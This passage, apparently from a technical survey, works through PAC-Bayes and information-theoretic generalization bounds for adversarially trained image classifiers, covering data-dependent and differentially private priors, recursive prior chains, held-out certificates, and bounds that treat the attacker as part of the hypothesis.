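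The spectral norm $\|W_i\|_2$ is the largest factor by which layer $i$ can stretch its input, and $\|W_i\|_F^2$ is the sum of the layer's squared weights. The formula differs from the clean bound only in having $C+b$ in place of $C$, because an attack can lengthen an input by up to $b$. The argument also works for other sets of allowed perturbations and for networks with connections that skip layers.

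The bound limits the gap between the error on training data and the error on new data, but a certificate also requires $R_S^{\mathrm{adv},\gamma}(w)$, the share of training images whose worst-case margin is at most $\gamma$. Gradient attacks give only a lower bound on this share, so the computational problem remains.

For modern networks the gap bound is vacuous anyway, because it multiplies the stretching factors of all the layers. If each of 19 layers can double the length of its input, the product is more than 500,000. Xiao and colleagues evaluated the bounds on 19-layer networks and compared them with measured gaps:

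| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data: measured gap | 1.1% | 9.2% | 23.6% |
| Clean data: bound | $1.33\times10^{4}$ | $1.34\times10^{9}$ | $3.41\times10^{11}$ |
| Under attack: measured gap | 9.7% | 51.4% | 78.8% |
| Under attack: bound | $3.23\times10^{4}$ | $5.97\times10^{10}$ | $1.66\times10^{13}$ |

The gap between two error rates cannot exceed 1. Since the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, reducing the bound for CIFAR-10 under attack to 1 would require more than $10^{21}$ times as many images, with the weights and margins unchanged.

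Xiao and colleagues use the bounds to explain why networks generalize worse under attack. Earlier bounds for attacked networks contained extra terms, which people could take as a possible cause. The new bound doesn't have those terms, and adversarially trained networks have larger values of $\Psi$, so Xiao and colleagues suggest that the size of the weights is the likelier cause. The results in their table give this explanation only limited support. From MNIST to CIFAR-100, the ratio of the attacked bound to the clean bound rises from 2.4 to 49, while the ratio of the measured generalization gaps falls from 8.6 to 3.3. The bounds correctly put the attacked gap above the clean one, but their ratios are far from the measured ones.

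Two extensions appeared in 2026. The work on message-passing graph networks extends norm-based bounds to models that take graphs as input, where an attacker can change node features. *S2O*, by Jin and colleagues, drops the usual assumption that the random changes to different weights are independent. Their bound depends on the correlations between weights, and they use it to derive a penalty for adversarial training. Neither extension makes bounds of this type informative for large networks.

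A bound that is too high to certify anything can still suggest a useful training method. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (Zifan Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds a penalty on the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. Adding Gaussian noise of small variance $\sigma^2$ to the weights raises the average loss by about $\sigma^2/2$ times this trace. The penalty therefore favours weights where PAC-Bayes noise would change the average loss little. Mustafa and colleagues say the method does well in robustness tests, but note that it gives no guarantee on the worst-case risk for new data.

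## Priors learned from data, and what they allow an attack to use

The worst-case loss is hard to compute, so it is often easier to bound the risk under one specified attack, provided the attack rule does not depend on the certifying sample $S$. The standard theorem also requires that the prior not depend on $S$, but a prior chosen without any data usually makes the KL term large. Researchers have therefore developed ways to learn the prior from data, and some of these allow the attack to be learned from data as well.

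### Splitting the sample

In 2007 Amiran Ambroladze, Emilio Parrado-Hernández and John Shawe-Taylor proposed dividing the data into two parts, $S_1$ and $S_2$, and learning the prior from $S_1$ alone. As *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) points out, the theorem only needs the prior to be independent of the examples that enter the empirical risk. If $S_2$ contains $m_2$ examples, the bound becomes

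$$\mathrm{kl}\big(R_{S_2}(Q)\,\big\|\,R_D(Q)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_{S_1})+\ln\frac{2\sqrt{m_2}}{\delta}}{m_2}.$$

The posterior $Q$ may still learn from both parts. The attack, like the prior, may use $S_1$ in any way. An attacker can memorise $S_1$, train a substitute network on it, fit a universal perturbation to it, or target any checkpoint from a training run that used only $S_1$. Viallard and colleagues, for example, attacked a prior trained on separate images.

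Using some of the images to learn the prior leaves fewer for the bound, which makes its denominator smaller. In the running example, a KL term of 2,500 on 50,000 images gives a gap of 0.158. For a split to reduce that gap, the KL term has to fall below about 1,246 if half the images go to the prior, or below about 243 if 90% do.

How far the bound falls depends on the training method. In *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on MNIST with networks trained to minimize a PAC-Bayes bound. Using half the data to learn the prior lowered the bound from 45.7% to 40.8% but raised the test error from 33.5% to 37.1%.

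Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, found much larger gains. They trained a network on all the data by ordinary gradient descent and centred the prior on the weights that the same procedure reached on only the first part. Their best MNIST bound was about 11%, compared with the previous best published figure of 46%. On CIFAR-10, minimizing the bound directly with this kind of prior gave an error of about 20% and a bound of about 23%.

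They also constructed a problem in which every data-free prior gives a vacuous bound, even one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution $D$. A linear classifier learns from 100 noisy examples with a shrinking step size, so the first example moves the weights 100 times as far as the last. The noise in the early examples stays in the final weights, and a prior chosen without those examples cannot account for it. Basing the prior on the first 24 examples lowers the bound to about 15%.

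A larger $S_1$ has a second advantage for adversarial certificates. It makes the prior more like the final network, so attacks on the two are probably more similar too. The certificate still covers only the attack on the prior.

### Differentially private priors and attacks

Sample splitting keeps the attacker away from $S_2$ altogether. Differential privacy lets the attacker use every example, as long as no single one has much influence. A randomized algorithm $\mathcal A$ is differentially private at level $\nu$ if

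$$\Pr[\mathcal A(S)\in E]\;\le\;e^{\nu}\,\Pr[\mathcal A(S')\in E]$$

for every set $E$ of possible outputs and all samples $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example. (The usual symbol for the level is $\varepsilon$, which here already stands for a perturbation.) At $\nu=0.1$, replacing one training image can make any outcome at most 10.5% more likely than it was.

Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, proved that a prior $P_S$ chosen by such an algorithm may use the whole certifying sample. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

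$$\mathrm{kl}\big(R_S(Q)\,\big\|\,R_D(Q)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_S)+\ln\frac{4\sqrt m}{\delta}}{m}+\frac{\nu^2}{2}+\nu\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The last two terms are the price of letting the prior see $S$. To see where they come from, suppose first that someone had computed the prior from an independent sample. The standard theorem would then hold, with some failure probability $\delta'$. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had shown in 2015 how far privacy limits the difference between that situation and the real one. Using $S$ itself multiplies the probability of any failure by at most $e^k$ and adds at most $\delta/2$, where

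$$k=\frac{\nu^2m}{2}+\nu\sqrt{\frac{m\ln(4/\delta)}{2}}.$$

Dziugaite and Roy therefore start from a failure probability of $\delta'=e^{-k}\delta/2$. This adds $k$ to the numerator of the standard bound, and dividing by $m$ gives the two extra terms.

The same argument works for attacks, although the paper does not discuss them. For any fixed pair of a prior and an attack rule, the standard theorem bounds the attack-specific risk. The privacy step works whether the prior, the attack rule, or both depend on the data, as long as both come from a private output.

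That condition is easy to meet, because anything computed from a private output without using the data again is private at the same level. If $\tilde w$ is a private function of $S$, then so is the rule "run 20 steps of PGD against $\tilde w$". If the prior is centred on $\tilde w$ and the attack also targets $\tilde w$, $\nu$ is counted only once. If two separate private runs produce the prior and the attack, their levels add up. The condition applies only to the rule that produces the perturbed training images. The images themselves need not be private, and could hardly be, since they look almost exactly like the originals.

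This allows two attacks that the standard theorem rules out. A trainer may store adversarial examples made against an early checkpoint if training up to that checkpoint was private. An attacker may target the centre of $Q$ if the weights at the centre are private. The attacker who memorised the training set still fails the test at every finite $\nu$, because replacing one training image changes the probability that the attack spares that image from 1 to 0.

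The table shows the cost for the running example, with 50,000 images, a KL term of 2,500 and $\delta=0.05$.

| Privacy level $\nu$ | Equivalent increase in the KL term | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 0.159 |
| 0.1 | 283 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 6,415 | 0.299 |
| 1 | 25,331 | 0.528 |
| 2 | 100,662 | above 1 |

The term $\nu^2/2$ has no $m$ in its denominator, so the square-root form gives a gap of at least $\nu/2$ however much data there is. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) notes that earlier privacy-based bounds need the privacy level to fall as the sample grows, and derives bounds for discrete data without this requirement.

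### What the noise does to accuracy

Privacy levels around 0.1 are strict. The private mechanism that Dziugaite and Roy analyse draws weights from a Gibbs distribution, which is proportional to $e^{-\lambda \tilde R_S(w)}$ times a fixed starting distribution, where $\tilde R_S$ is a smooth training loss. A large $\lambda$ concentrates the distribution on weights that fit the data, while a small $\lambda$ keeps it close to the starting distribution. If the loss has a range of length $\Delta$, one draw is private at level $\nu=2\lambda\Delta/m$.

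Their MNIST experiment used 50,000 images, $\Delta=4$ and $\lambda=1{,}000$ for the prior, which gives $\nu=0.16$ and adds about 1% to the right-hand side of the bound. They then trained posteriors with larger values of $\lambda$ on the same images:

| $\lambda$ for the posterior | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 12% | 21% |
| 30,000 | 7% | 35% |
| 100,000 | 6% | 65% |

These posteriors do not have to be private, because the theorem covers every $Q$ and the experiment involves no attack. If an attacker targeted weights drawn from the posterior, those weights would have to be private too. By the formula above, the second stage of training alone would then have $\nu=0.48$ at a test error of 12%, which forces a gap of at least 0.24. At a test error of 7% it would have $\nu=4.8$, and the bound would be vacuous. In this experiment, a private attacker could therefore learn only from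 a rather inaccurate network. These results are old and come from one small fully connected network, so they are a weak guide to what better private training could achieve.

Nobody can sample exactly from a Gibbs distribution over the weights of a neural network, so Dziugaite and Roy approximate it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise added at each step. They can justify this for the prior because a prior centred close to a private one changes the KL term only a little. The same justification does not work for attacks, because a small change in the weights can make PGD find a quite different perturbation. Weights close to private ones therefore do not guarantee an attack close to a private one.

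Adversarial training seems to make privacy harder. He, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training*, measure its strength as the factor by which it enlarges the largest gradient any example can produce. They treat the randomness of batch selection as the source of privacy, model it as Laplace noise, and prove a privacy guarantee that weakens as this factor grows. It weakens because an example with a larger gradient moves the weights further. Their guarantee is also of a weaker type, which lets the privacy inequality fail by a small additive amount, so the theorem above does not directly apply to it.

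### Any prior at all, if one average stays small

The general inequality of Rivasplata and colleagues lets the prior be any function of the data, which they call a stochastic kernel. What remains is to bound the exponential moment $\xi$, the average of $e^{f(S,h)}$ over samples and over hypotheses drawn from the prior, and this takes a different argument for each type of prior. They carry it out for a Gibbs prior that uses the full sample, with a loss between 0 and 1 and $f=\sqrt m\,(R_D-R_S)$. The result is

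$$R_D(Q)-R_S(Q)\;\le\;\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_S)+2\Big(1+\frac{2\lambda}{\sqrt m}\Big)+\ln\frac{1+\sqrt e}{\delta}\right].$$

With $m=50{,}000$, $\lambda=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, a posterior equal to the prior has a gap of at most 0.107. The bound uses all the data and has no separate privacy term. But the KL term is no longer under a square root, so a KL divergence above $\sqrt m\approx 224$ makes the bound vacuous.

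The proof shows that replacing one training example barely changes the Gibbs distribution. This argument requires the loss to stay fixed, so it lets the prior depend on the training data but doesn't relax the restrictions on the attack.

An adversarial training loop would need a similar stability result for the loss itself. Let $\omega_S$ be an attack that depends on the sample $S$, and keep the prior data-free for simplicity. The result would have to show that replacing one example in $S$ changes the loss under $\omega_S$ by at most $\beta$, for any fixed hypothesis and any input.

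- On average over samples, the attacked training risk would fall below the true attacked risk by at most $\beta$. To see this, swap a training example with a fresh one. The only difference left is whether the attacker learned from the example it is attacking.
- Replacing one example would change the gap between the two risks by at most $2\beta+1/m$.

McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about functions that no single data point can change much, then bounds the exponential moment. With $f$ equal to $s$ times the gap, for any fixed $s>0$,

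$$\ln\xi\;\le\;s\beta+\frac{s^2(2\beta m+1)^2}{8m}.$$

Dividing by $s$ and choosing it well gives a gap of roughly

$$\beta+(2\beta m+1)\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{2m}}.$$

At $\beta=0$ this is the usual square-root bound. At $\beta=1/m$ the square root is multiplied by three, which raises the bound in the running example from 0.158 to about 0.475. A $\beta$ of only 0.001 raises the factor to 101, which makes the bound useless.

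So the loop would have to be extremely stable. A proof would have to show that a single image among 50,000 barely moves the weights, and that such a small move barely changes the damage the attack does. The 0-1 loss makes the second part harder to prove. If the attack is deterministic, a prediction either stays the same or flips, so $\beta$ is either 0 or 1. The memorising attacker has $\beta=1$. A proof would need a smooth loss, a randomized attack, or a bound on how often predictions flip.

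### A chain of priors

Sample splitting also loses information about how much data trained the prior. The bound's denominator counts only the remaining examples, whether the prior was trained on 300 images or 30,000. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls this a "leaky" pipeline, because the information is lost each time a posterior becomes the next prior.

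Wu and colleagues fix the leak by splitting the risk as well as the data. If $P_1$ is a prior learned from $S_1$, then for any number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1,

$$R_D(Q)=\big[R_D(Q)-\gamma R_D(P_1)\big]+\gamma R_D(P_1).$$

The last term is the risk of $P_1$, a distribution learned from data. Its PAC-Bayes bound can use all the examples in $S_1$ and $S_2$, because $P_1$ is a posterior relative to the earlier, data-free prior $P_0$. The term in brackets is the excess loss, and its bound uses $P_1$ as a prior and only the examples in $S_2$.

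The method gains most when $Q$ and $P_1$ tend to err on the same images, because their losses then largely cancel and the difference varies little. The usual kl bound cannot benefit from this low variance. But the difference between two 0-1 losses, with the second scaled by $\gamma$, takes only the values $-\gamma$, $0$, $1-\gamma$ and $1$, so Wu and colleagues rewrite it as a sum of three yes-or-no variables and apply the kl bound to each.

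The same step can be repeated over $T$ chunks of data. $P_t$ is learned from chunks 1 to $t$, and the bound on its excess loss uses chunks $t$ to $T$, so chunk $t$ is used both to train $P_t$ and to evaluate it.

For MNIST, Wu and colleagues split the 60,000 training images into eight chunks, ranging from 469 images to 30,000 in the last, and set $\gamma=\tfrac12$ at every step. The bound fell from 61.2% for the first distribution to 15.8% for the last, whose test error was 9.7%. At the last step, the KL term was about 0.0006 per example. The best competing method, which split the data in half and measured excess loss against a single reference network, gave a bound of 19.2%. Using few chunks worked less well, and with two chunks the bound was 32.1%, worse than the competing method's, although the test error was already lower.

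These experiments used clean data, but the conditions of the theorem show when an attack could be refreshed. Let $R_t$ be the risk under an attack $\omega_t$, which may differ from link to link. The decomposition

$$R_t(P_t)=\big[R_t(P_t)-\gamma_t R_{t-1}(P_{t-1})\big]+\gamma_t R_{t-1}(P_{t-1})$$

is still an identity, since it only adds and subtracts the same number. Chunks $t$ to $T$ evaluate the bracket, so apart from $P_t$ everything in it has to come from earlier chunks. The attack $\omega_t$ may therefore learn from chunks 1 to $t-1$, and in particular it may target $P_{t-1}$. The first attack can use no data at all.

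In this chain, an attack on each chunk can target only a model trained on earlier chunks. With the MNIST chunks above, the final certificate could cover an attack on a model trained on the first 30,000 images, but not an attack on $Q$. A smaller last chunk would bring the attacked model closer to $Q$ but leave fewer examples for the last link in the chain.

Refreshing the attack can also loosen the bound. If the new attack raises the final model's error by ten percentage points, the excess loss rises by ten points, and the bound rises by roughly the same amount. If the old and new attacks fool different images, the losses also cancel less, which makes the excess loss harder to bound.

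### Attacking the finished model

Allowing the prior to depend on the data does not allow the attack to depend on the final posterior. The memorising attacker is a counterexample. If the prior is learned from $S_1$ and the attacker spares only the 5,000 examples in $S_2$, the split bound with a KL term of 0 gives 0.028, while the true error is 1. A better prior cannot help, because the KL term is already at its minimum. A private prior would not make the bound valid either if the attack were not private.

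The simplest way to certify a finished model against attacks on itself does not use PAC-Bayes. Freeze the model and the attack, then run the attack on $n$ examples that played no part in choosing either. The losses are independent and their mean is the attack-specific risk, so Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{held-out error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

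With 10,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, the gap is 0.012. The kl version, which Wu and colleagues restate, is tighter when errors are rare. It gives a bound of 5.6% for a held-out error of 5%, and 31.1% for a held-out error of 30%.

A guarantee computed on held-out data remains valid however the attack depends on the training data. The attacker may know the final weights, the whole training set and every checkpoint. The model can be a single network with fixed weights, so the guarantee needs neither a Gibbs classifier nor the factor of 2 for a majority vote. Against the memorising attacker, the held-out error would be 100%, so it would not give a misleading impression of robustness.

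If the developers adjust the model or the attack after seeing the test result, they need fresh examples. Trying 100 attacks from a list fixed in advance raises the gap to 0.019. The certificate applies only to the attacks tested. Replacing the attack with randomized smoothing's certificate for each image would turn the same calculation into a bound on the smoothed classifier's worst-case risk.

Dziugaite and colleagues concede that someone who only wants the tightest bound should use most of any extra data for training and hold out a small part for testing. They object that a held-out test "merely certifies that a learned classifier generalizes" without explaining why. A PAC-Bayes bound at least relates the gap between training and test error to a measurable quantity, how far training moved the model from the prior. An explanation would be useful for adversarial training because the gap there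 is so large.

PAC-Bayes also lets a trainer choose freely among posteriors, whereas a held-out bound loosens with each comparison. It needs no separate test set, which helps when labelled data are scarce. With 1,000 examples, holding out 200 gives a gap of 0.087. A PAC-Bayes bound on all 1,000 would have a gap at least that small if the KL term were below about 8. That is a very small KL term for a neural network with a data-free prior, but not for one with a good prior. The last link in the MNIST chain, for example, had a KL term of about 18 for 30,000 examples.

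## Treating the model and its attacker as one hypothesis

An attacker who learns from the sample $S$ makes the loss depend on $S$, which the standard theorem does not allow. One fix is to make the attacker part of the hypothesis, so that the KL term accounts for what the attacker has learned, as it does for the model.

### A prior over attackers

Let $\phi$ stand for everything the attacker has learned from the sample, such as the weights of a substitute network, a stored checkpoint or a pattern to add to every image. A rule fixed before the sample then turns $\phi$, the hypothesis $h$ and an example $z=(x,y)$ into a distribution $\omega_\phi(\cdot|h,z)$ over perturbations. The loss of the pair $(h,\phi)$ is

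$$\ell\big((h,\phi),z\big)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\omega_\phi(\cdot|h,z)}\;\ell\big(h,(x+\varepsilon,y)\big).$$

For a fixed pair $(h, \phi)$, this loss depends only on $z$, which is all the proof requires, and its mean is the attack-specific risk of $h$ against $\phi$. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues state the theorem for every rule that maps samples to distributions over hypotheses, and a hypothesis can be a predictor paired with an attacker.

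So let $\bar P$ be a prior over pairs and $\bar Q$ the posterior over pairs that training and attacking produce. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $\bar Q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(R_S(\bar Q)\,\big\|\,R_D(\bar Q)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\bar Q\|\bar P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}}{m}.$$

The chain rule for KL divergence splits the cost into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\bar Q\|\bar P)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar Q(\phi|h)\,\big\|\,\bar P(\phi|h)\big).$$

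The first term is the usual complexity penalty for the model. The second is the complexity penalty for the attacker given the model, and its prior may depend on $h$.

This joint bound follows directly from the standard theorem and does not come from the literature on adversarial training. Chatzipantazis, Pertigkiozolou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Augmentation Distributions using Transformed Risk Minimization*, built a bound in the same way for data augmentation. They learn an image classifier together with the random rotations, scalings, flips and crops to apply to its inputs. They treat the random transformation as the first layer of a randomized predictor, and their bound has separate penalties for the network's weights and for the transformations.

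The transformations add little to the complexity term because a few numbers describe them. Suppose the classifier rotates an image with probability 0.6, by an angle from a tenth of the permitted range. With the prior that Chatzipantazis and colleagues use, this choice adds about 2.6. Without this penalty, training would usually settle on no transformation, because unchanged images are the easiest to fit. An attacker who learns from $S$ poses a similar danger, since an attack that is weak on the training images makes the model look robust.

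Their result does not apply directly to PGD, because their transformations depend on neither the image nor the network. They also say their bounds may be vacuous for deep networks, and they use the bounds mainly to derive a training penalty.

### What different attackers cost

The table applies the joint bound to the running example, with 50,000 images, a KL term of 2,500 for the model and $\delta=0.05$.

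| What the attacker uses | Extra KL cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The scored network itself | 0 | 0.158 |
| One of 100 attacks listed in advance | at most 4.6 | 0.159 |
| One full-strength pattern for all CIFAR-10 images | at most 2,129 | 0.215 |
| One independent draw from $Q$ | 2,500 | 0.224 |
| Five independent draws from $Q$ | 12,500 | 0.387 |
| The exact centre of $Q$ | infinite | vacuous |

PGD against the scored network adds nothing to the bound's complexity term, because the rule already takes $h$ as input and $\phi$ can be empty. The same is true of the kernels that Viallard and colleagues use, which are fixed in advance.

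With a uniform prior over $T$ listed attacks, the attacker adds $\ln T$ to the KL term if it settles on one attack, which matches the earlier union bound, and less if it chooses at random among several. The prior can also favour likely attacks. Settling on an attack with prior probability one half adds only $\ln 2\approx0.7$.

The standard theorem does not cover universal perturbations fitted to the sample, but treating the model and its attacker as one hypothesis does, with a moderate increase in the KL term. Suppose the attacker adds one pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, raising or lowering each of its 3,072 values by the maximum amount. There are $2^{3072}$ such patterns, so a uniform prior over them adds $3{,}072\ln2\approx2{,}129$ to the KL term, however the attacker used the training images to choose the pattern. Bounding the damage from the most harmful pattern would also require the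 highest training error over all patterns, which a gradient search may miss.

The KL term now also penalises an attacker that has memorised the sample. For this attacker, $\phi$ is the list of training examples, and any prior chosen in advance gives that exact list of continuous values probability zero, so the KL term is infinite.

### Attacking another draw from the posterior

Suppose an attacker has one network $h'$ drawn from $Q$ and uses it to attack another network $h$, drawn independently. This could happen if the attacker repeats the owner's randomized training on the same data. With a prior that draws both networks independently from $P$, the cost is

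$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\times Q\,\|\,P\times P)=2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P).$$

To compute the certificate, the trainer draws pairs of networks from $Q$, runs PGD on every training image against one network of each pair, and scores the other on the resulting adversarial images. The average error, plus a small allowance for the limited number of pairs, goes into the theorem with the doubled KL term. If that error is 30%, the kl form gives a bound of 52.1%, compared with 45.5% for the same error under a direct attack.

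The larger complexity term is hard to justify if the trainer can choose the attack. Running PGD directly against $h$ adds nothing to this term and usually does more damage than perturbations made for a different network. The doubled bound is useful mainly when the expected attacks are computed on a substitute network.

An attacker might combine several draws to approximate the majority vote. Each draw adds another $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, so in the running example the gap reaches 1 at 39 draws. This approach therefore cannot provide a certificate against an attack on the vote itself.

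For small models, a better prior can avoid the doubling. The attacker's network is usually close to $h$, since both come from $Q$, and the prior for $\phi$ may depend on $h$. If $Q$ is a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the best Gaussian prior centred on $h$ has variance $2\sigma^2$, and the attacker's expected cost is

$$\frac d2\ln2\approx0.35\,d,$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. For a linear classifier with 785 weights, this is 272 instead of 2,500, and the gap is 0.167 instead of 0.224. The saving disappears above about 7,200 weights. For the MNIST network of Mustafa and colleagues, with 4.8 million weights, the cost would be about 1.7 million.

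The KL term also doubles in bounds for majority votes on clean data. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues, 2020) uses the tandem loss, the probability that two networks drawn independently from $Q$ both err on the same example. If the vote is wrong, networks with at least half the weight are wrong, so two random draws both err with probability at least one quarter. The vote's risk is therefore at most four times the expected tandem loss. Bounding that loss requires a PAC-Bayes theorem for pairs of networks, whose KL term is $2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$.

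Their pairs contain two voters, while the pairs here contain a voter and an attacker. Combining the two ideas gives a certificate for a vote attacked through one independent draw from $Q$, but the KL term is three times the original, which loosens the bound. In the running example, the bound is 56% even when the training tandem loss is zero, whereas doubling the Gibbs bound gives 19% when there are no training errors. The tandem loss helps when voters err on different images and the KL term is small.

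### Exact weights cost too much

An attacker who targets the centre of $Q$ needs its exact weights. Ordinary training computes these deterministically from the sample and its own random choices, so once those choices are known, the attacker's posterior is a single point. A continuous prior gives any single point probability zero, which makes the KL term infinite. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note that bounds based on KL divergence become vacuous whenever the prior gives no density to something the algorithm may return, even if only rarely.

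Chatzipantazis and colleagues had a small version of this problem, because their method may leave an image unchanged. They solved it by giving "no change" a positive prior probability, set to 1% in their experiments. This works for an outcome that can be specified in advance, but a network's trained weights can't be. Treating each weight as one of the $2^{32}$ values it can take in computer memory makes the KL term finite, but it is still about 22 per weight, or more than 100 million for 4.8 million weights.

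The attacker can instead add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\tau$ to the central weights before running PGD. If the attacker's prior is a Gaussian of the same width, centred on the initial weights, the attacker's KL term in the running example is $2{,}500\,(\sigma/\tau)^2$. With noise twice as wide as $Q$, this term is 625 and the bound on the gap is 0.177. With noise half as wide as $Q$, the term is 10,000 and the bound is 0.354, and at a tenth of the width the bound is vacuous. More noise reduces the KL term but makes the noisy network less like the real one, and the certificate covers only the attack computed on the noisy network.

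*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) analyses ordinary training by adding virtual noise only in the proof. The noise makes the information term finite, but the bound then includes a penalty for how much the loss changes when the noise is removed. For an attacker, this penalty would measure how much the attacked loss changes when the attacker's weights move slightly. It may not be small, because a slight move can make PGD jump to a quite different perturbation. Letting the virtual noise adapt to the training history can add a separate KL term.

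### Paying for the whole training path

Perturbations stored during training depend on many checkpoints. To cover all of them, let $\phi$ be the whole sequence of weights $W_0,\dots,W_T$, with the final network as $h$. The cost of this pair is finite if each training step adds Gaussian noise:

$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta_t\,g_t+\sqrt{2\eta_t/\beta}\;\xi_t,\qquad \xi_t\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient on the perturbed batch, $\eta_t$ is the step size, and a larger $\beta$ means less noise. The prior is a similar random path that uses a forecast $\hat g_t$ in place of $g_t$. The forecast may depend on the weights so far but not on $S$. The batch order and PGD's random starts add nothing to the bound if they are drawn independently of the data, because the prior can use the same ones.

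At each step, given the same past, the two paths have Gaussian distributions with equal variance $2\eta_t/\beta$ and centres a distance $\eta_t\|g_t-\hat g_t\|$ apart. The usual formula for two such Gaussians gives the cost of each step, and the chain rule adds up the steps:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{path})=\frac{\beta}{4}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t\,\mathbb{E}\,\|g_t-\hat g_t\|^2.$$

This sum covers the model as well as the attacker, because the path ends at the final weights. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates* (Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues, 2019) uses the same decomposition to bound the complexity term for the final weights alone, so there the sum over the path is only an upper bound, and possibly a loose one. When an attacker uses every checkpoint, the guarantee has to include the whole sum.

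The KL term grows quickly during training. Suppose $\beta=50{,}000$, the step size is 0.01, and the squared distance between the gradient and its forecast is 1. Each step then adds 125 to the KL term, so 20 steps add 2,500. One pass through 50,000 images in batches of 128 takes 391 steps and gives a bound of 0.70 on the generalization gap. The bound reaches 1 after about two passes, but adversarial training usually makes many more. Adversarial training can also enlarge the gradients, and doubling their size quadruples the KL term if the forecast is zero.

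The KL divergence for the final weights alone need not grow with training time. *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues, 2025) studies the continuous-time version of noisy gradient descent. It assumes either weights confined to a box or a small penalty on their size, matched to the random initialization, and proves that the KL divergence between the final weights and the initial distribution never exceeds $\beta$ times the expected initial loss. For ten classes, the initial cross-entropy loss is typically about $\ln10\approx2.3$. With the figures above, the KL divergence for the whole training path exceeds this limit after 921 steps, whatever the noise level.

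Harel and colleagues' proof uses a version of the second law of thermodynamics, in which the KL divergence of the weight distribution from a stationary distribution never increases during training. They know the stationary distribution because each step follows the gradient of one fixed, smooth loss. In adversarial training, the exact worst-case loss has kinks, and PGD's approximate perturbations may give update directions that are not the gradient of any fixed function, so the result doesn't carry over directly. Even on clean data, they obtained non-vacuous bounds only on small two-class problems, and they describe these bounds as not very tight.

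The total KL is smaller when the attacker keeps only one checkpoint $W_t$. It is at most the KL for $W_t$ plus the path KL for the steps after it. If the KL for $W_t$ is 2,500 and training stops 20 steps later, this bound is 5,000 on the figures above, the same as the total for two independent draws. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (2024) instead bounds the generalization gap at every moment of a continuous-time path simultaneously. Harel and colleagues point out that such bounds grow with training time.

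### The same charge on average

Mutual information measures how much a random output reveals about the sample. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, used it to bound the expected generalization error. Applied to a model and its attacker, with a loss between 0 and 1, their bound becomes

$$\big|\mathbb{E}\,[R_D(\bar Q)-R_S(\bar Q)]\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{I(S;h)+I(S;\phi\,|\,h)}{2m}}.$$

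The expectation is over samples. $I(S;h)$ is the information the model contains about the sample, and $I(S;\phi|h)$ is the additional information the attacker contains about it.

PAC-Bayes and mutual-information bounds both penalize the learned model's dependence on the training sample. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) notes that the KL term, averaged over samples and computed with the best possible prior, equals the mutual information between the sample and the model. That prior is the average of the posterior over samples drawn from $D$, so computing it would require knowing $D$. Any other prior makes the average KL term at least as large.

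Mutual information also shows that an independent second draw from $Q$ at most doubles the complexity term on average. The second network's information about the training data partly overlaps with the first's, and a prior that depends on $h$ exploits this overlap.

A bound that holds only on average over training samples cannot certify the result from the one dataset a trainer has, but its complexity term can measure information about one example at a time. This helps when a deterministic attacker has continuous weights, because those weights can contain infinite information about the whole sample. *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (2023) notes that such per-example bounds can still be non-vacuous.

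For example, suppose the model is fixed, the pixels are independent Gaussian variables, and the attacker learns only the average of 50,000 images with 3,072 values each. The average carries infinite information about the whole sample, but only about 0.031 nats about any one image, so the expected gap is at most 0.124. Measuring information per image does not improve the bound for the memorising attacker, because its list reveals each training example exactly.

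### Finding a prior that is close enough

With a good prior, covering the attacker as well as the model would loosen the bound only slightly. In the last step of the MNIST experiment by Wu and colleagues, the KL term was about 18 for 30,000 examples. With the ordinary square-root bound, doubling a term of that size raises the gap only from 0.021 to 0.027. But that KL term comes from clean data and a prior trained on the earlier images. A similar approach for attackers would train a substitute network on one part of the data and centre the attacker's prior on it, so that the KL term counts only what the attacker learns from the rest. The attacker would still need real noise in the weights.

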